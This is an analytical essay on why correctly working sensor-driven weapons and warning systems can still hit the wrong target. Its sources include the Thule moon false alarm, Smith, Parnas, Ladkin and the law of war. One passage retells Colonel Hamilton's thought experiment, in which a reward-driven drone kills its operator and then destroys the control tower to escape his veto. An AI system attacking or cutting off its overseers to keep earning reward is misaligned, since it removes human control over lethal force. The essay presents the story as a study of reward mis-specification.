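# Why a perfectly reliable sensor-driven defence system can still be catastrophic: the problem of specifying what counts as a threat

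## How a sensor-driven system decides that something is a threat

A sensor-driven defence system monitors an area with radar, heat sensors or other instruments and reacts when something there matches a description of a threat. Armed forces have used such systems for decades, and the landmine is the crudest. The Phalanx gun, which entered service in 1980 and which more than twenty states besides the United States have adopted, is far more elaborate. It searches for incoming missiles and aircraft, tracks them, fires and checks the result without operator input (Sari, 2026, *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*). Early-warning systems use satellites, radars and computers to scan a much larger area and report a missile attack on a country, but they do not fire weapons.

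All of these need a threat definition, a fixed set of conditions under which the system treats something as dangerous. Somebody has to write those conditions before the threat appears, without knowing everything else the sensors will detect. A system can therefore apply its threat definition without malfunctioning and still destroy an airliner, or report an attack that nobody launched, because something harmless met the conditions.

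### From echo to gunfire

In this invented example, a warship carries a radar, a computer and a gun. To defend against missiles that skim the sea, its designers program the computer to treat as a missile any object that flies faster than 200 metres per second, lower than 50 metres, and on a course that will pass within 500 metres of the ship. A friendly jet then returns at 240 metres per second, 30 metres above the water, heading straight for the ship. A friendly jet could plausibly match the programmed description, because the Royal Navy has flown Hawk training jets low over the sea to imitate such missiles so that radar operators and gunners can practise.

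A radar sends out pulses and times the echoes. An echo that returns after 133 microseconds comes from an object 20 kilometres away, since the pulse travels out and back at the speed of light. That delay and the direction of the antenna are the raw data, and they don't include the object's nationality or intentions. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a legal paper by the International Committee of the Red Cross, lists other things that systems can measure, including heat, light, movement, shape, velocity, weight, sound and electromagnetic signals.

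Software then extracts features from the data by joining successive echoes into a track and computing speed, height and course from that track. The system now represents the jet as three numbers: a speed of 240 metres per second, a height of 30 metres, and a distance of zero metres between its projected path and the ship.

The computer compares those numbers with the threat definition, which people who work on weapons call a target profile. Article 36, a British organisation that promotes public scrutiny of weapons, built a 2019 discussion paper around the idea. The ship's designers wanted to identify enemy missiles, but radar cannot measure whether something is an enemy, so they used proxies, which are measurable features that stand in for what the sensors cannot detect. Article 36 calls the profile an approximation of human intent. Landmines are the plainest example. A typical anti-personnel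 mine is meant for people, but it explodes when more than about 10 kilograms compresses a spring, so an animal or a cart can also set it off. An anti-vehicle mine that needs 150 kilograms excludes most of those, but a tractor can still set it off as well as a tank.

Measurements are noisy, so designers usually add a threshold, which is how closely an object must match the profile before the system acts. Suppose the ship's computer scores each track by the share of recent echoes that satisfy all three conditions, and fires when the score reaches 90 per cent. A lower threshold would let the gun fire sooner but on less evidence, while a higher one would reduce false alarms, but a real missile might arrive while the computer was still collecting echoes. Article 36 describes a similar trade-off in the profile itself, where a narrow profile misses genuine targets whose data do not match it and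 a crude one includes things that nobody wanted to hit.

The jet matches the missile on all three features that count, so it gets the same score, and any threshold that makes the system shoot down the missile also makes it shoot down the jet. Only a new feature could separate them, such as an exception for aircraft that transmit a friendly code. But the code is another proxy, so the exception will fail to protect a friendly jet whose transmitter has broken and will protect an enemy who has copied the code.

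The last step in the chain is firing the gun. The jet covers those 20 kilometres in 83 seconds, so every step, including any taken by a human, must fit within that time.

With machine learning, software derives the profile from examples, such as thousands of images of tanks, so nobody has to write the rule by hand. The system still has a definition of a threat, but it is much harder to read. Article 36 warns that people may be unable to find out which characteristics trigger recognition, and that a falsely matched object may look nothing like the target to a human.

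### Three ways to shoot down the wrong aircraft

The ship can hit a friendly jet for different reasons. One is a sensor error. If the jet is flying at 3,000 metres but a radar fault puts it at 30, the program correctly applies a sound rule to a false reading. Another is a program error, such as a misplaced minus sign in the code that turns "outbound" into "inbound" even though the radar works and the jet is flying away from the ship.

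A defence system can kill a friendly pilot even when every part of it works as designed. If the system defines a threat as any aircraft that is fast, low and inbound, a friendly jet approaching that way meets the definition. The gun will fire on it even if the radar measures the jet's height to the metre and the code contains no mistakes.

Ordinary reliability testing is good at finding sensor errors and program errors. Engineers fly an aircraft past at a known height to check the radar's reading, and they feed recorded tracks into the program to check that its output follows the rule. Each test compares the system's behaviour with its specification, the formal statement of what the system must do. The specification requires the system to fire on the low-flying jet, so it passes the test when it fires. A gun that applies the rule correctly 999 times in 1,000 will fire on 999 of every 1,000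 friendly jets that approach in this way, and a perfectly reliable one will fire on all of them.

Software engineers make a standard distinction between reliability and safety. In Fort Hays State University's *CSCI 441* course notes, reliability concerns whether a system conforms to a given specification, while safety concerns whether it can cause damage, whether or not it conforms. According to the notes, a system must be reliable to be safe, but reliability alone is not enough.

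Real accidents show that a program can meet its specification and still produce a disaster. When the brakes of an Airbus failed at Warsaw airport, the inquiry found no errors in the braking software, according to O'Reilly's *12.2 Safety requirements*, a textbook excerpt. The software did what its specification required, but the specification had left out a rare situation that arose that day. Slides from INCOSE, the International Council on Systems Engineering, describe a case involving weapons. On a planned test, a US Navy pilot aimed at the aircraft in front of him and fired a dummy missile. Nobody involved knew that the software would substitute another missile if the chosen one was badly placed. An antenna stood between the dummy and the target, so the software launched a live missile from a better position. Both accounts come from teaching material and are told to illustrate a lesson,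 so they don't show how common such accidents are. Friendly jets have also been shot down in reality. In March 2003 a US Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado, an accident that McCarthy analysed in an MIT thesis as a product of interacting parts and systemic factors.

Militaries know about the problem. The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which governs such weapons in the American forces, uses the term "unintended engagement" for force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not mean to attack. The loss of the jet fits that term, although nothing broke. The department also lists "unanticipated situations on the battlefield" among the causes of failure. Before development starts, its reviewers must verify that a weapon's target-selection logic accounts for risks to non-targets.

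It is less clear what a tester can do about this. Article 36 gives the example of a weapon that homes in on the heat of vehicle engines. It would be wrong to test it only on armoured vehicles and then tell a commander that it attacks armoured vehicles, because the test would not show what else gives off that heat. But there is no natural end to the list of other things that might. A tester can check the harmless objects on a list, so the jet is a problem only if nobody thought to include it.

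The risk of a false match grows with the number of harmless objects the system encounters. Suppose that one harmless object in 1,000 fits the threat definition. The chance that at least one of *n* harmless objects will fit it is 1 − 0.999ⁿ, which is about 10 per cent after 100 objects and 63 per cent after 1,000. The same gun with the same software is therefore much riskier beside a busy airfield than in an empty ocean, so its safety can't be measured without considering where it is used.

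### Systems that fire and systems that report

The US Department of Defense calls a weapon system autonomous if, once activated, it can "select and engage" targets without further human input. The ICRC's definition is similar, as is the June 2026 draft text from the chair of the United Nations expert group on such weapons, which Sari quotes. None of these definitions requires artificial intelligence. The ICRC counts mines as unsophisticated autonomous weapons, though the American directive does not cover them. Article 36 reported in 2019 that Germany had proposed a much narrower definition, covering only systems able to reason towards a goal without a pre-defined set of goals. That definition would exclude the warship's gun.

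Sari finds the word "select" ambiguous. The operator normally chooses a category, such as enemy vehicles of a certain kind, and the machine finds an instance of it. If choosing the category is part of selection, then a person does some of the selecting even when the weapon is fully autonomous. That reading fits the jet, because people wrote the description it matched, although nobody picked out that particular aircraft.

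If the warship's radar and computer were moved to a cliff and connected to an alarm in a command post instead of a gun, every step before the last would be unchanged. The jet would set off the alarm just as surely, but the alarm itself would kill nobody. Sari draws the legal line here. Decision-support systems, software that recommends targets or assessments to people, have no physical effects of their own, and at least one human decision comes between their output and any use of force. The final output of an early-warning system is likewise a report.

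The danger then depends on how people respond to the report. Staff who receive a false alarm can telephone another radar station, wait and stand down. They have less opportunity to do this if the procedure allows launch on warning, which means firing nuclear weapons on a report of attack before any enemy warhead has landed. Under such a procedure, a false report could start a nuclear war, whereas a gun that fires at the wrong target destroys one aircraft. How well people can guard against a false alarm depends on what they have time to do and what other information they can consult. Sari notes that some automated tools leave the operator little to do except confirm.

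### What the human does

Weapons vary in the same way. Some require a person to approve each attack, which many writers call having a human "in the loop" and which roughly matches the Pentagon's "semi-autonomous" category. Under the Pentagon's definition, the operator must have chosen an individual target or a specific group, such as a particular flight of enemy aircraft, rather than a general class. An officer who switches on the ship's gun with permission to shoot at sea-skimming missiles has approved a general class of targets, which, as the system identifies them, includes the jet.

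Alternatively, a person supervises the system and can veto its decisions ("on the loop"). The gun then fires unless somebody stops it, so an officer who hesitates has in effect consented. The American directive still classes such a weapon as autonomous, but it exempts supervised defences of crewed ships against sudden attack from its special senior review. The ICRC reports that almost all of today's autonomous weapons have an operator who supervises them in real time and can intervene.

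According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, Russia deployed a drone in February 2025, the V2U, that can reportedly find, choose and attack targets without an operator, even where jamming blocks radio control.

One machine can often run in more than one of these ways. Just Security gives the example of Anduril's Altius drone. The company has marketed it as having an operator on the loop, but its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator makes the final decision on each target. The American terms are not settled either. Weaver (2026), in *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*, reported that President Trump told the military in June 2026 to speed up its adoption of AI. A White House memorandum on the subject gave the Pentagon 90 days to review and update the directive.

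None of these arrangements changes the threat definition. An officer on the warship can save the jet only if she knows something beyond the three numbers, perhaps from a flight schedule or a radio call. If her screen shows speed, height, course and the word "missile", her approval takes a few seconds and adds very little protection.

### Five views of the problem

Some computer scientists argue that a correct system is only as good as its model, the simplified picture of the world on which both the specification and the program are based. Checking the program against the specification does not show whether that model matches the world. A legal objection is that heat, shape and speed do not show whether a person or object is a lawful target, because that depends on context. Others object on moral grounds that killing requires a judgement no machine has, however well its definitions fit. Defenders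 of automation reply that frightened and tired people also shoot down the wrong aircraft, and that a well-specified machine would do so less often. Others take a more practical view, accepting that threat definitions will sometimes fail to fit the situation and relying on strict limits on where, when and against what a system may operate.

The warship example shows where the sides disagree. If the ship's threat definition never confused a jet with a missile, most of the worry about models would go away, but the moral objection to machine killing would remain. The case for the machine is stronger when it is compared with a human gunner rather than with perfection. If the airspace were closed to friendly jets, the definition would not need to improve, provided that commanders could keep the airspace closed in the middle of a war. The sides also disagree about how much a person at the console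 would help.

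## The view that a correct system is only as good as its model of the world

On 5 October 1960 the American early-warning radar at Thule, Greenland, falsely signalled a large Soviet missile attack because it was picking up echoes from the rising moon. Brian Cantwell Smith (1985) used this alarm in *The Limits of Correctness*, written for a symposium on unintentional nuclear war, to argue that no mathematical proof can make a defence system safe. Researchers had learned to prove that short programs meet their specifications. Smith argued that even if every warning system came with such a proof, it would not show whether the model behind the program matched the world.

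### The moon over Thule

In Smith's account, the officers who met to assess the alarm used common sense to dismiss it. They knew that international tension was not especially high, the equipment was new, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York. Smith took the story from a 1972 book that relied on newspaper reports.

The official version gives a different reason. *History of BMEWS 1957-1964*, Ray's study for the US Air Defense Command, confirms the date and the cause, and adds that the station had entered service only days earlier. The alarm reached level five, then the highest, at the air defence headquarters in Colorado. Staff there treated it as false because no predictions of where the missiles would land followed. A Time article about a television re-creation of that night similarly reports that the computers showed neither a launch site nor a target. The officers may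 well have considered Khrushchev's whereabouts too, but the system had no information about them. It did have the information that impact predictions were missing, and a more careful program could have checked for them before raising the alarm.

Ray's figures help explain how the moon could look like an attack. Thule's radars swept two fans of pulses, one 3.5 degrees above the horizon and one at 7 degrees, and had a range of about 2,500 nautical miles. An echo from that distance returns in about 31 milliseconds, but one from the moon takes about two and a half seconds. By then the radar has sent many more pulses, and the late echo can look like a prompt echo of a later pulse. The moon crossed the lower fan and, 20 minutes later, the upper one. A missile from the Soviet Union could not have climbed that slowly, because its whole flight would have taken 33 to 46 minutes.

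Gene McManus (1996), in *BMEWS*, a memoir of his work as a technician at Thule, recalled that the angles and speeds of the echoes did not fit the program's definition of a threat, but there were so many echoes that they overwhelmed the computer. His details need some caution, because he places the headquarters inside Cheyenne Mountain, while Ray puts it at Ent Air Force Base. Wright (2015), in *The Moon and Nuclear War*, gives a more dramatic version, in which the system reported an attack with 99.9 per cent certainty, a figure that Ray does not give. McManus, Ray, Wright and the National Security Archive all attribute the false alarm to the moon.

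If McManus is right, the moon never met the threat definition, and the fault lay in how many echoes the computer could handle. Either way, the designers had not accounted for the moon. Ray's summary of the Air Force's 1957 requirement lists meteors and atmospheric phenomena as sources of false alarms that the network had to reject, but not the moon. Time's *Reaching for the Moon* reported that the radars "worked up to every specification" and that "they worked too well". Engineers then added what McManus calls a "Moon Gater", which changed the receiver's frequency every second and a half, so that by the time an echo came back from the moon, the receiver was tuned to another frequency.

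### What a proof of correctness proves

Before they write a program, designers have to decide which features of the world it will represent. Smith gives the example of a traffic light that detects waiting vehicles by their metal. Its model counts something as traffic only if it contains a certain amount of iron, so the light doesn't detect a bicycle and the cyclist is left waiting. Smith accepts that designers have to leave things out, since a model that included everything would be far too complicated to use. But the light controls a real junction, which cyclists use even though the model omits them.

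Smith distinguished the program's relation to the model from the model's relation to the world. Logicians have a precise theory of how programs correspond to models, but he argued that nobody had a theory of how models correspond to the world.

A proof of correctness deals only with the program and the model. Designers write a specification, which states the result they want, and a program, which gives the steps for reaching it. For a milk company, the specification might require one delivery to each shop by the shortest total route, while the program would begin with "drive four blocks north, turn right". The proof shows that following those steps will achieve the stated result. Because the specification and the program are written in terms of the same model, a fact missing from the model is missing from both, and the proof still succeeds. Smith wanted his colleagues to call this "relative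 consistency" instead of "correctness".

The warship's model, for example, contains only an object's speed, height and course. A mathematician could prove that the gun's program fires on every object that is fast, low and inbound, and on nothing else, but not that it never fires on friendly aircraft, because the model has no way to represent whether an aircraft is friendly.

Smith shows how a program can be proved to meet its specification and still be useless. The specification is to take a number *C* and produce *A* and *B* such that *A* × *B* = *C*. Suppose the program tries *A* = 1, 2, 3 and so on, stops at the first *A* that divides *C* exactly, and sets *B* to *C* ÷ *A*. The program always stops, since 1 divides every whole number, and when it stops *A* × *B* must equal *C*. But given 14, it returns 1 and 14, when the programmer wanted 2 and 7.

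She can add the conditions *A* ≠ 1 and *B* ≠ 1, but a program that returns −1 and −14 satisfies the new specification, because their product is also 14. Smith's example ends there. Requiring both numbers to be greater than 1 gives 2 and 7, but then 13 has no answer, and she must decide what the program should do with it.

Her specification failed to capture what she intended, whereas the Thule designers' model of the world left out the moon. A proof of correctness would not expose either mistake, though Smith grants that constructing one often reveals mistakes, because it forces people to write out their model in full.

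Edsger Dijkstra, one of the pioneers of proof, was among the computer scientists who defended it more modestly. He wanted the specification to act as a "firewall" between the question of whether people would like a machine that met it, which he left to psychology and experiment, and the question of how to build such a machine, which he thought mathematics could solve. Michael Jackson, in *Engineering and Software Engineering*, replies that the two cannot be kept apart once software controls physical things. People must judge radiotherapy software by whether patients receive the right dose in the right place, so its developers need to know about the machine, the staff and the patients. Dijkstra had observed that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence. According to the blogger egdaylight, who writes on the history of computing, Jackson took inspiration from Smith and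 applied the same limit to formal reasoning about machines that control the material world.

### Why more care does not close the gap

Smith uses a contract for a refrigerator to show why even careful designers could have overlooked the moon at Thule. A company orders a refrigerator with an internal temperature of 3 to 6 degrees Celsius, a maximum power use of 200 watts, a manufacturing cost under 100 dollars and a volume of half a cubic metre. Nothing in those terms rules out a machine that weighs more than a ton or shoots out projectiles when the door opens. The company can add clauses against both, but it relies on hundreds of other properties that no one will think to write down.

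The same contract is also too strict. If a customer unplugs the refrigerator or puts a working toaster inside it, the temperature will soon rise above 6 degrees, and under the contract's literal terms he has not received a refrigerator. To exclude his complaint, the contract would have to describe proper use as well as the product. A threat definition can be too loose and too strict in the same way. People fill the gaps in a contract with common sense, but Smith remarked in passing that computer programs do not have it.

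Simulation has the same limits. Designers can only simulate what they have modelled, so a successful run shows only that the program agrees with the model. Suppose the designers of the Thule system had tested it with thousands of simulated attacks, mixed with the meteors and atmospheric disturbances in the requirement. It could have passed every test even if none included a moonrise. Smith concluded that only real use tests whether the model fits the world, and he thought people come to trust most programs this way.

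Engineers can make good progress this way without any general theory. Jackson gives the example of early pendulum clocks, which ran faster in winter and slower in summer until clockmakers devised a pendulum that compensated for temperature. The Moon Gater was a similar repair, and Ray describes others made after electrical interference, and later satellites, set off more false alarms. But learning from mistakes is much riskier with a nuclear warning system than with a clock.

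Smith thought some subjects were easier to model than others. He borrowed the term "systematic domains" from the computer scientist Winograd for areas in which people can list the relevant objects and relationships clearly in advance. The flight paths of aircraft approaching an airport are fairly systematic, because aircraft follow known routes and obey known physics. Conflicts between people are much less systematic, because the participants have intentions, respond to one another and can do things that nobody has listed. Smith drew a comparison with a telephone company, which can model its lines and the number of calls very well but not what the callers will say. He noted that even at airports, people work alongside the computers because unforeseen things happen.

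A ballistic missile follows a predictable arc, and Ray explains that an early-warning computer can use a few measurements of its position to forecast where it will land to within a radius of 300 miles. Officers cannot calculate in this way whether a government has decided to start a war.

### Parnas on missile-defence software

On 28 June 1985, David Parnas resigned from a Pentagon advisory panel on the computing needs of the Strategic Defense Initiative. The initiative, which critics called "Star Wars", was President Reagan's plan to shield the United States from nuclear missiles. Parnas had worked on military software for years and did not object to weapons research in general. In the essays he submitted with his resignation, *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (Parnas, 1985), he argued that nobody would ever have good reason to trust this particular system.

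Parnas began with a difference between software and older kinds of engineering. When continuous mathematics describes a device, a small change in the input produces a small change in the output, so engineers can test a few points and infer the behaviour between them. They cannot do this with software, because one altered digit can send a program down an entirely different path, and large programs have too many possible states to test them all. Programmers therefore reach acceptable reliability by trial and error. He recalled that the Navy flew programmers to its ships by helicopter to make corrections, and that the walls of computer trucks in Vietnam still had debugging notes on them.

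Programmers could not have perfected missile defence by trial and error, because nobody could have tested the system under realistic conditions and the battle would have been too short for them to correct anything. Enemy action might have destroyed an unpredictable part of the network of sensors and computers, and the remaining machines would still have had to meet strict deadlines under a workload nobody could forecast. The software would also have been larger than any before it. Smith cites an estimate of at least 10 million lines, while Parnas had seen no correctness proof for a program anywhere near 500 lines long.

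Most of these reasons are independent of Smith's. They concern the chance that a huge, untested program will contain errors, and they would be much weaker if engineers could test the system in battle and repair it. Smith's argument would apply even to an error-free ten-line program. The warship's gun illustrates the difference, because Smith's argument applies to it and Parnas's main objections hardly do. Its crew can test it at sea and programmers can correct it, but the friendly jet still fits the definition.

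Parnas's argument overlaps with Smith's in one place. Parnas points out that programmers must make assumptions about enemy weapons to write software that recognises them, and that an enemy can change those weapons on the day of battle. The software would also have to separate warheads from decoys without its designers knowing what either would look like. He adds that even a proof would be of little use, because nobody had a specification that could be trusted. His version of the problem is in one respect worse than Smith's, because the moon resembled a missile only by accident, while an enemy would study the system's model and look for ways round it.

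### Ladkin's reply

Peter Ladkin (1996), in *Limiting Program Verification*, argues that Smith claims too much. A scale model of an aircraft in a wind tunnel resembles the real one only in some respects, and an engineer who relies on it has to know which ones. But a count of five oranges in a bowl does not imitate the oranges, and it is exactly true even though it leaves out their colour and taste. Ladkin concludes that some programs, such as those that only do arithmetic, need no imitation of the world. For these, people can prove that the program does what they want, provided that the hardware works.

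Ladkin also adapts an argument that Bishop Berkeley made against John Locke. On a common reading, Locke held that people perceive only ideas of objects. Berkeley replied that nobody could then check whether an idea resembled its object. Ladkin argues similarly that if designers had access to the world only through models, they could never tell a good model from a bad one. Sometimes they can, so they must have some direct knowledge of the world, and in those cases they could put that knowledge straight into the specification.

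These arguments refute the claim that no proof can ever show that a system does what its users intend. They are much less reassuring about defence systems, as Ladkin accepts. He calls requirements, the statement of what users want, the logical weak point of any system, and gives missile early warning as a case where people may be unable to establish precisely whether the system matches their intentions.

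Smith's own distinction helps locate the mistake. "Fast, low and inbound" is an accurate description of the friendly jet, just as "five" is an accurate count of the oranges. Smith wrote that every abstraction does some "violence" to its subject, but this description does not distort the jet. The error is in inferring "missile" from it, because that inference depends on facts the description omits.

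### People also work from partial models

Smith conceded that people also reason from simplified models of the world, and that an officer with a few seconds to decide whether to destroy Europe should worry us as much as a computer given the same time. He therefore rejected the usual debate about whether machines can match people. He argued that no person or machine can do justice to such a situation in a few seconds, so governments should use treaty negotiations to find ways to slow their weapons down.

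Smith still thought that societies expect something different of people than of machines. A soldier's orders are always incomplete, and a court martial can punish him for following them blindly, so armies rely on his judgement in situations the orders don't cover. Whether a machine could have such judgement is partly a moral question. Ladkin thinks that designers can include people in a formal specification by making it conditional, so that it guarantees the system will behave in a stated way if the operator follows the manual. But that guarantee no longer holds once the operator departs from the manual, which is what Smith would want her to do when the manual doesn't fit the situation.

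Extra time is useful only if people can learn something new while they wait. At Thule the minutes helped because the predicted impacts failed to appear. But one side cannot slow things down alone. The Thule network was meant to give at least 15 minutes' warning of a real attack, and a country that spent longer checking would have lost the chance to get its bombers off the ground. That is presumably why Smith proposed the idea for treaties rather than as a rule for designers.

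### When examples and points replace written rules

Smith was writing about programs whose developers state their model explicitly. Other software learns what counts as a threat from examples. Engineers label each example, as "missile" or "aircraft" for instance, and training adjusts the software until its answers agree with the labels. The labelled examples serve as a specification, because training counts an answer as wrong only when it differs from the label.

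Suppose engineers train a replacement for the warship's program on 10,000 recorded radar tracks, half from sea-skimming missiles and half from airliners at cruising height. They then test it on another 2,000 tracks held back from the same collection. The software could get every one of these right by learning to label anything low as a missile. It would then label the low-flying friendly jet as a missile too, despite its perfect score. The test measured only agreement with the labels in one collection of tracks, none of which came from a low-flying jet. Smith's two relations still apply to trained software. One is now between the software and its examples, and the other is between those examples and the conditions in which the ship will operate. Engineers call a mismatch of the second kind distribution shift.

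Unfamiliar objects are a further difficulty, because a program that can only classify objects as "missile" or "aircraft" will classify the moon as one of them. Its designers can add a third category, "unknown", but they must then use the examples they have to decide how unusual a track must be to count as unknown. Learning does have an advantage, because software can pick up regularities that no programmer would have written down, and engineers can add tracks of low-flying jets to the examples once somebody notices they are missing. The labels may also be wrong, because an analyst who marks an old track as "hostile" is making a judgement, and the software will learn any mistakes she makes.

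Large language models learn from enormous quantities of text and can answer everyday questions that no programmer foresaw, so Smith's remark that programs have no common sense is now dated. If an officer asked what could send strong radar echoes back from just above the horizon, a model might well suggest the moon, which could make it a useful check on an alarm. Its answer would still depend on what the officer told it and on its training text, so it would be one more piece of evidence to weigh.

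Other systems learn from a reward, a score that goes up when the software does what its designers want. The reward is then the specification, and it can go wrong in the same way as the factoring program. A well-known illustration is Colonel Tucker Hamilton's thought experiment about an American drone that attacked its own operator. The Guardian reported it on 1 June 2023 as the result of a simulation, but no such simulation took place. *Rise of the Machines or Just a Routine Test?* (Wood, 2023) recounts how the Air Force denied running one and how Hamilton explained what he had meant.

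In the story, the drone earns points for destroying enemy air defences, but a human operator can forbid an attack. The drone loses points when he does, so it kills him. Its designers then instruct it not to kill the operator, and it destroys the control tower that relays his orders. As when the factoring program moved from 1 and 14 to −1 and −14, the new condition rules out one unwanted answer but still allows another. Hamilton called the outcome plausible. An invented story can show that such a reward permits attacks like these, but it provides no evidence of how often a trained drone would learn to make them.

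Wood is more hopeful. He argues that even if the simulation had been real, it would have been a successful test, because engineers run tests to find such behaviour before a weapon enters service. He says a drone that did this would fail the Pentagon's review, and that public outrage at each bad result would encourage manufacturers to hide the next one. He cites six F-22 fighters whose computers crashed in February 2007 as they crossed the international date line, apparently because the software could not handle the jump in time. The pilots got home and engineers soon fixed the fault.

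The F-22 case is a good argument for openness about failures, though this failure emerged on an ordinary flight after the aircraft had entered service. In Hamilton's story, a simulator could reveal the flaw only if it included the operator and the tower as things the drone could hit. If it had modelled the operator only as a yes-or-no signal, the drone could not have attacked him, and the test would not have revealed the flaw.

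## The view that sensor data cannot show who or what is a lawful target

A model of a battlefield could include everything that sensors measure and still leave out most of what makes an attack lawful. Under the law of war, whether an army may attack someone depends on which side that person belongs to, what they are doing, what they intend and what is happening around them. Lawyers who raise this objection can accept that an object fits a weapon's target profile perfectly, but they deny that this makes it a lawful target.

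Threat is not a physical property, and it is not quite the legal test for a target either. Even an instrument that could measure danger would miss some lawful targets and flag some civilians. An enemy soldier asleep in barracks is no danger to anyone at that moment, but the other side may generally attack him, although Maya Brehm's November 2019 policy note for Article 36 records a continuing dispute about whether it may do so at any time. A shopkeeper who guards his door with a shotgun is dangerous to anyone who tries to break in, but he is a civilian.

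### Whom and what an army may attack

The basic rule, distinction, requires armies to distinguish combatants from civilians and military objectives from civilian objects, and to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. In Brehm's summary, an army may attack members of a state's armed forces and members of an organised armed group who have a continuous combat function. Everyone else is a civilian, whom the law protects from direct attack except while they take a direct part in hostilities.

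Whether a civilian is taking a direct part in hostilities can depend on his motive. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian who steals weapons from a military base. If he wants them for his own gain, he is not participating in hostilities and keeps his protection from attack. If he is stealing them to help the enemy, soldiers may attack him while he is doing so. A camera would record the same actions in both cases.

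Soldiers also gain protection when they are *hors de combat*, or "out of the fight", because they are surrendering or are too badly wounded or sick to defend themselves. States have not agreed on a single way to surrender. According to the ICRC, Belgium and France are among the states that treat a white flag as a sign of surrender, while Canada and the United States treat it as a request to talk. A soldier laying down his rifle may produce much the same sensor data as one about to raise it to fire. A wounded man may lie still, wave his arms in pain or crawl towards the enemy for help, and his legal position can change within seconds.

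An object is a lawful target only if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action, and destroying, capturing or neutralising it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A warship contributes by its nature, and a bridge can contribute by its purpose when enemy forces are about to cross it. A hotel can contribute by its use while troops are sleeping there, but it looks the same from the air the day after they leave.

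An attack on a lawful target can still be unlawful. The rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians and their property would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. An attacker therefore has to judge the surroundings as well as the target. A target profile that fits a tank in an empty field also fits an identical tank beside a full school.

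Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty, also requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do "everything feasible" to verify that the target is lawful. If they doubt whether someone is a civilian, they must presume that he is. States disagree about how much doubt should stop an attack. Sari reports that the British manual applies this presumption only where the doubt is "substantial", while Norway's allows an attack if the target is more likely than not to be lawful, and France and Spain require reasonable certainty. He thinks no fixed standard could be right, because the certainty needed depends on what the attack would gain and how much harm a mistake would do. The designers of the warship's gun had to choose a threshold, such as 90 per cent, but the law does not specify one.

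### A profile for a vehicle and a profile for a person

In Article 36's 2019 paper on target profiles, Richard Moyes distinguishes two ways of using force. A commander can choose a place and a time, for example by ordering her guns to shell a crossroads at noon because she believes the enemy will be there. Or she can choose a kind of thing and let a machine detect where and when one appears, in which case the profile has to replace her judgement about what is there. Moyes draws the result as two overlapping circles, one containing the things people intend to attack and the other containing the things that fit the profile. The circles nearly coincide for a weapon that recognises individual enemy ships by their sound, but they overlap much less for a landmine.

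An army that wants to destroy enemy troop carriers on a road might send up an armed drone whose target profile is any vehicle six to eight metres long with a hot engine. A lorry taking flour to a village fits this profile, and so does a troop carrier that the enemy has turned into an ambulance. The drone will miss a carrier parked under a net with its engine cold, as well as soldiers who drive to the front in a borrowed hatchback.

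How often the drone hits the right target depends on the traffic as well as the profile. Say the profile fits nine in ten troop carriers and one in twenty civilian vehicles. On a road with 10 carriers and 20 civilian vehicles, about nine carriers and one civilian vehicle will fit, so a drone that strikes one of these at random has a 90 per cent chance of hitting a carrier. If families start to flee and the number of civilian vehicles rises to 400, about 20 of those will fit, and the chance of hitting a carrier falls to 31 per cent. Moyes makes the same point without numbers, and adds that a commander could not excuse destroying civilian vehicles by saying she did not know they fit the profile.

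The designers could add an exception, so that the drone holds its fire when its camera detects a red cross. Moyes objects that this reverses the legal presumption. The law treats things as civilian unless there is evidence that they are not, whereas the exception protects only what the software can recognise, so civilians would have to make themselves recognisable. A red cross would be no more dependable than the friendly code in the warship example, and if armies painted it on their lorries to exploit the exception, people might stop respecting the emblem. Moyes is less worried about a ship's missile defence that stops firing when an aircraft is about to cross its line of fire. Protected objects can approach a ship in only a few identifiable ways, so the feature could be manageable, provided that the crew does not supervise the gun less because of it.

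A profile for a person has the same faults. A profile of an upright, adult-sized figure carrying a long, rigid object fits a farmer with a hoe, a civilian with a hunting rifle, and a soldier walking forward to hand over his weapon. It misses a machine-gunner lying flat and an officer directing artillery by radio. Brehm argues that detecting a firearm would not be enough to make the person holding it a valid target, even in combination with data on clothing, gestures, height and location.

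Some of these mistakes are recognition errors that better software could correct. An image-recognition program could probably learn to tell a hoe from a rifle. But it could not learn to distinguish the two weapons thieves in pictures, because the pictures do not differ. Another sensor would help only if it picked up evidence of the thief's motive, such as a telephone call, and a person or a program would then have to interpret what he said.

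Human observers cannot see motives either. In "signature strikes", drone operators attacked groups of men whose identities they did not know, because the men had characteristics associated with terrorist activity. As Brehm notes, people took part in all of these strikes, and critics still objected that the characteristics did not match the legal categories and rested on too little evidence. Those objections apply to poor criteria whether a person or a machine uses them. A human operator does have one advantage, because he may notice that the men are carrying a coffin and call off the strike, even if nobody listed coffins in advance as a reason to do so.

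### Not knowing who, what, when or where

Users of an autonomous weapon do not choose which person or object will trigger a strike, and the ICRC points out that they probably will not know. They also will not know exactly when and where the strike will happen, or who else it will affect. A gunner who fires at a hotel can ask whether the troops are still inside, but someone who activates a weapon that may strike a hotel in the next few hours has to predict whether troops will be inside when it does. She also cannot weigh the harm to bystanders without knowing where the strike will fall.

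The ICRC's solution is to make her responsible for every strike that could happen. In its view, the attack begins when she activates the weapon, because nobody intervenes after that. It compares this with landmines, where several rules apply from the moment a soldier lays the mine. She must therefore be satisfied at activation that any strike will be lawful, whatever triggers it, anywhere in the area and for as long as the weapon is active. She must also allow for changes she could reasonably foresee.

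This test is hard to meet for the drone above the road. If the army could reasonably expect civilian vehicles to trigger strikes, the ICRC would regard activating the drone as an indiscriminate attack, which is unlawful even if the drone hits only troop carriers. The ICRC would take the same view if the commander did not know what else might fit the profile, and it compares using a weapon whose effects she cannot anticipate to "blind firing".

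Taken literally, the requirement to know what else might fit is impossible to meet because nobody can list everything, which is the problem Smith illustrated with his refrigerator contract. Limiting the requirement to what is "reasonably foreseeable" makes it possible to meet, but a commander could then satisfy the law and still hit something that nobody had thought of. The ICRC accepts that such an assessment is possible only if there are few possible outcomes, so it wants strict limits on where, when and against what these weapons operate.

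### The four parts of verifying a target

Sari divides the duty to verify a target into four parts. They are easiest to follow in a case without an autonomous weapon, such as a headquarters that learns of an enemy rocket launcher hidden in a wood.

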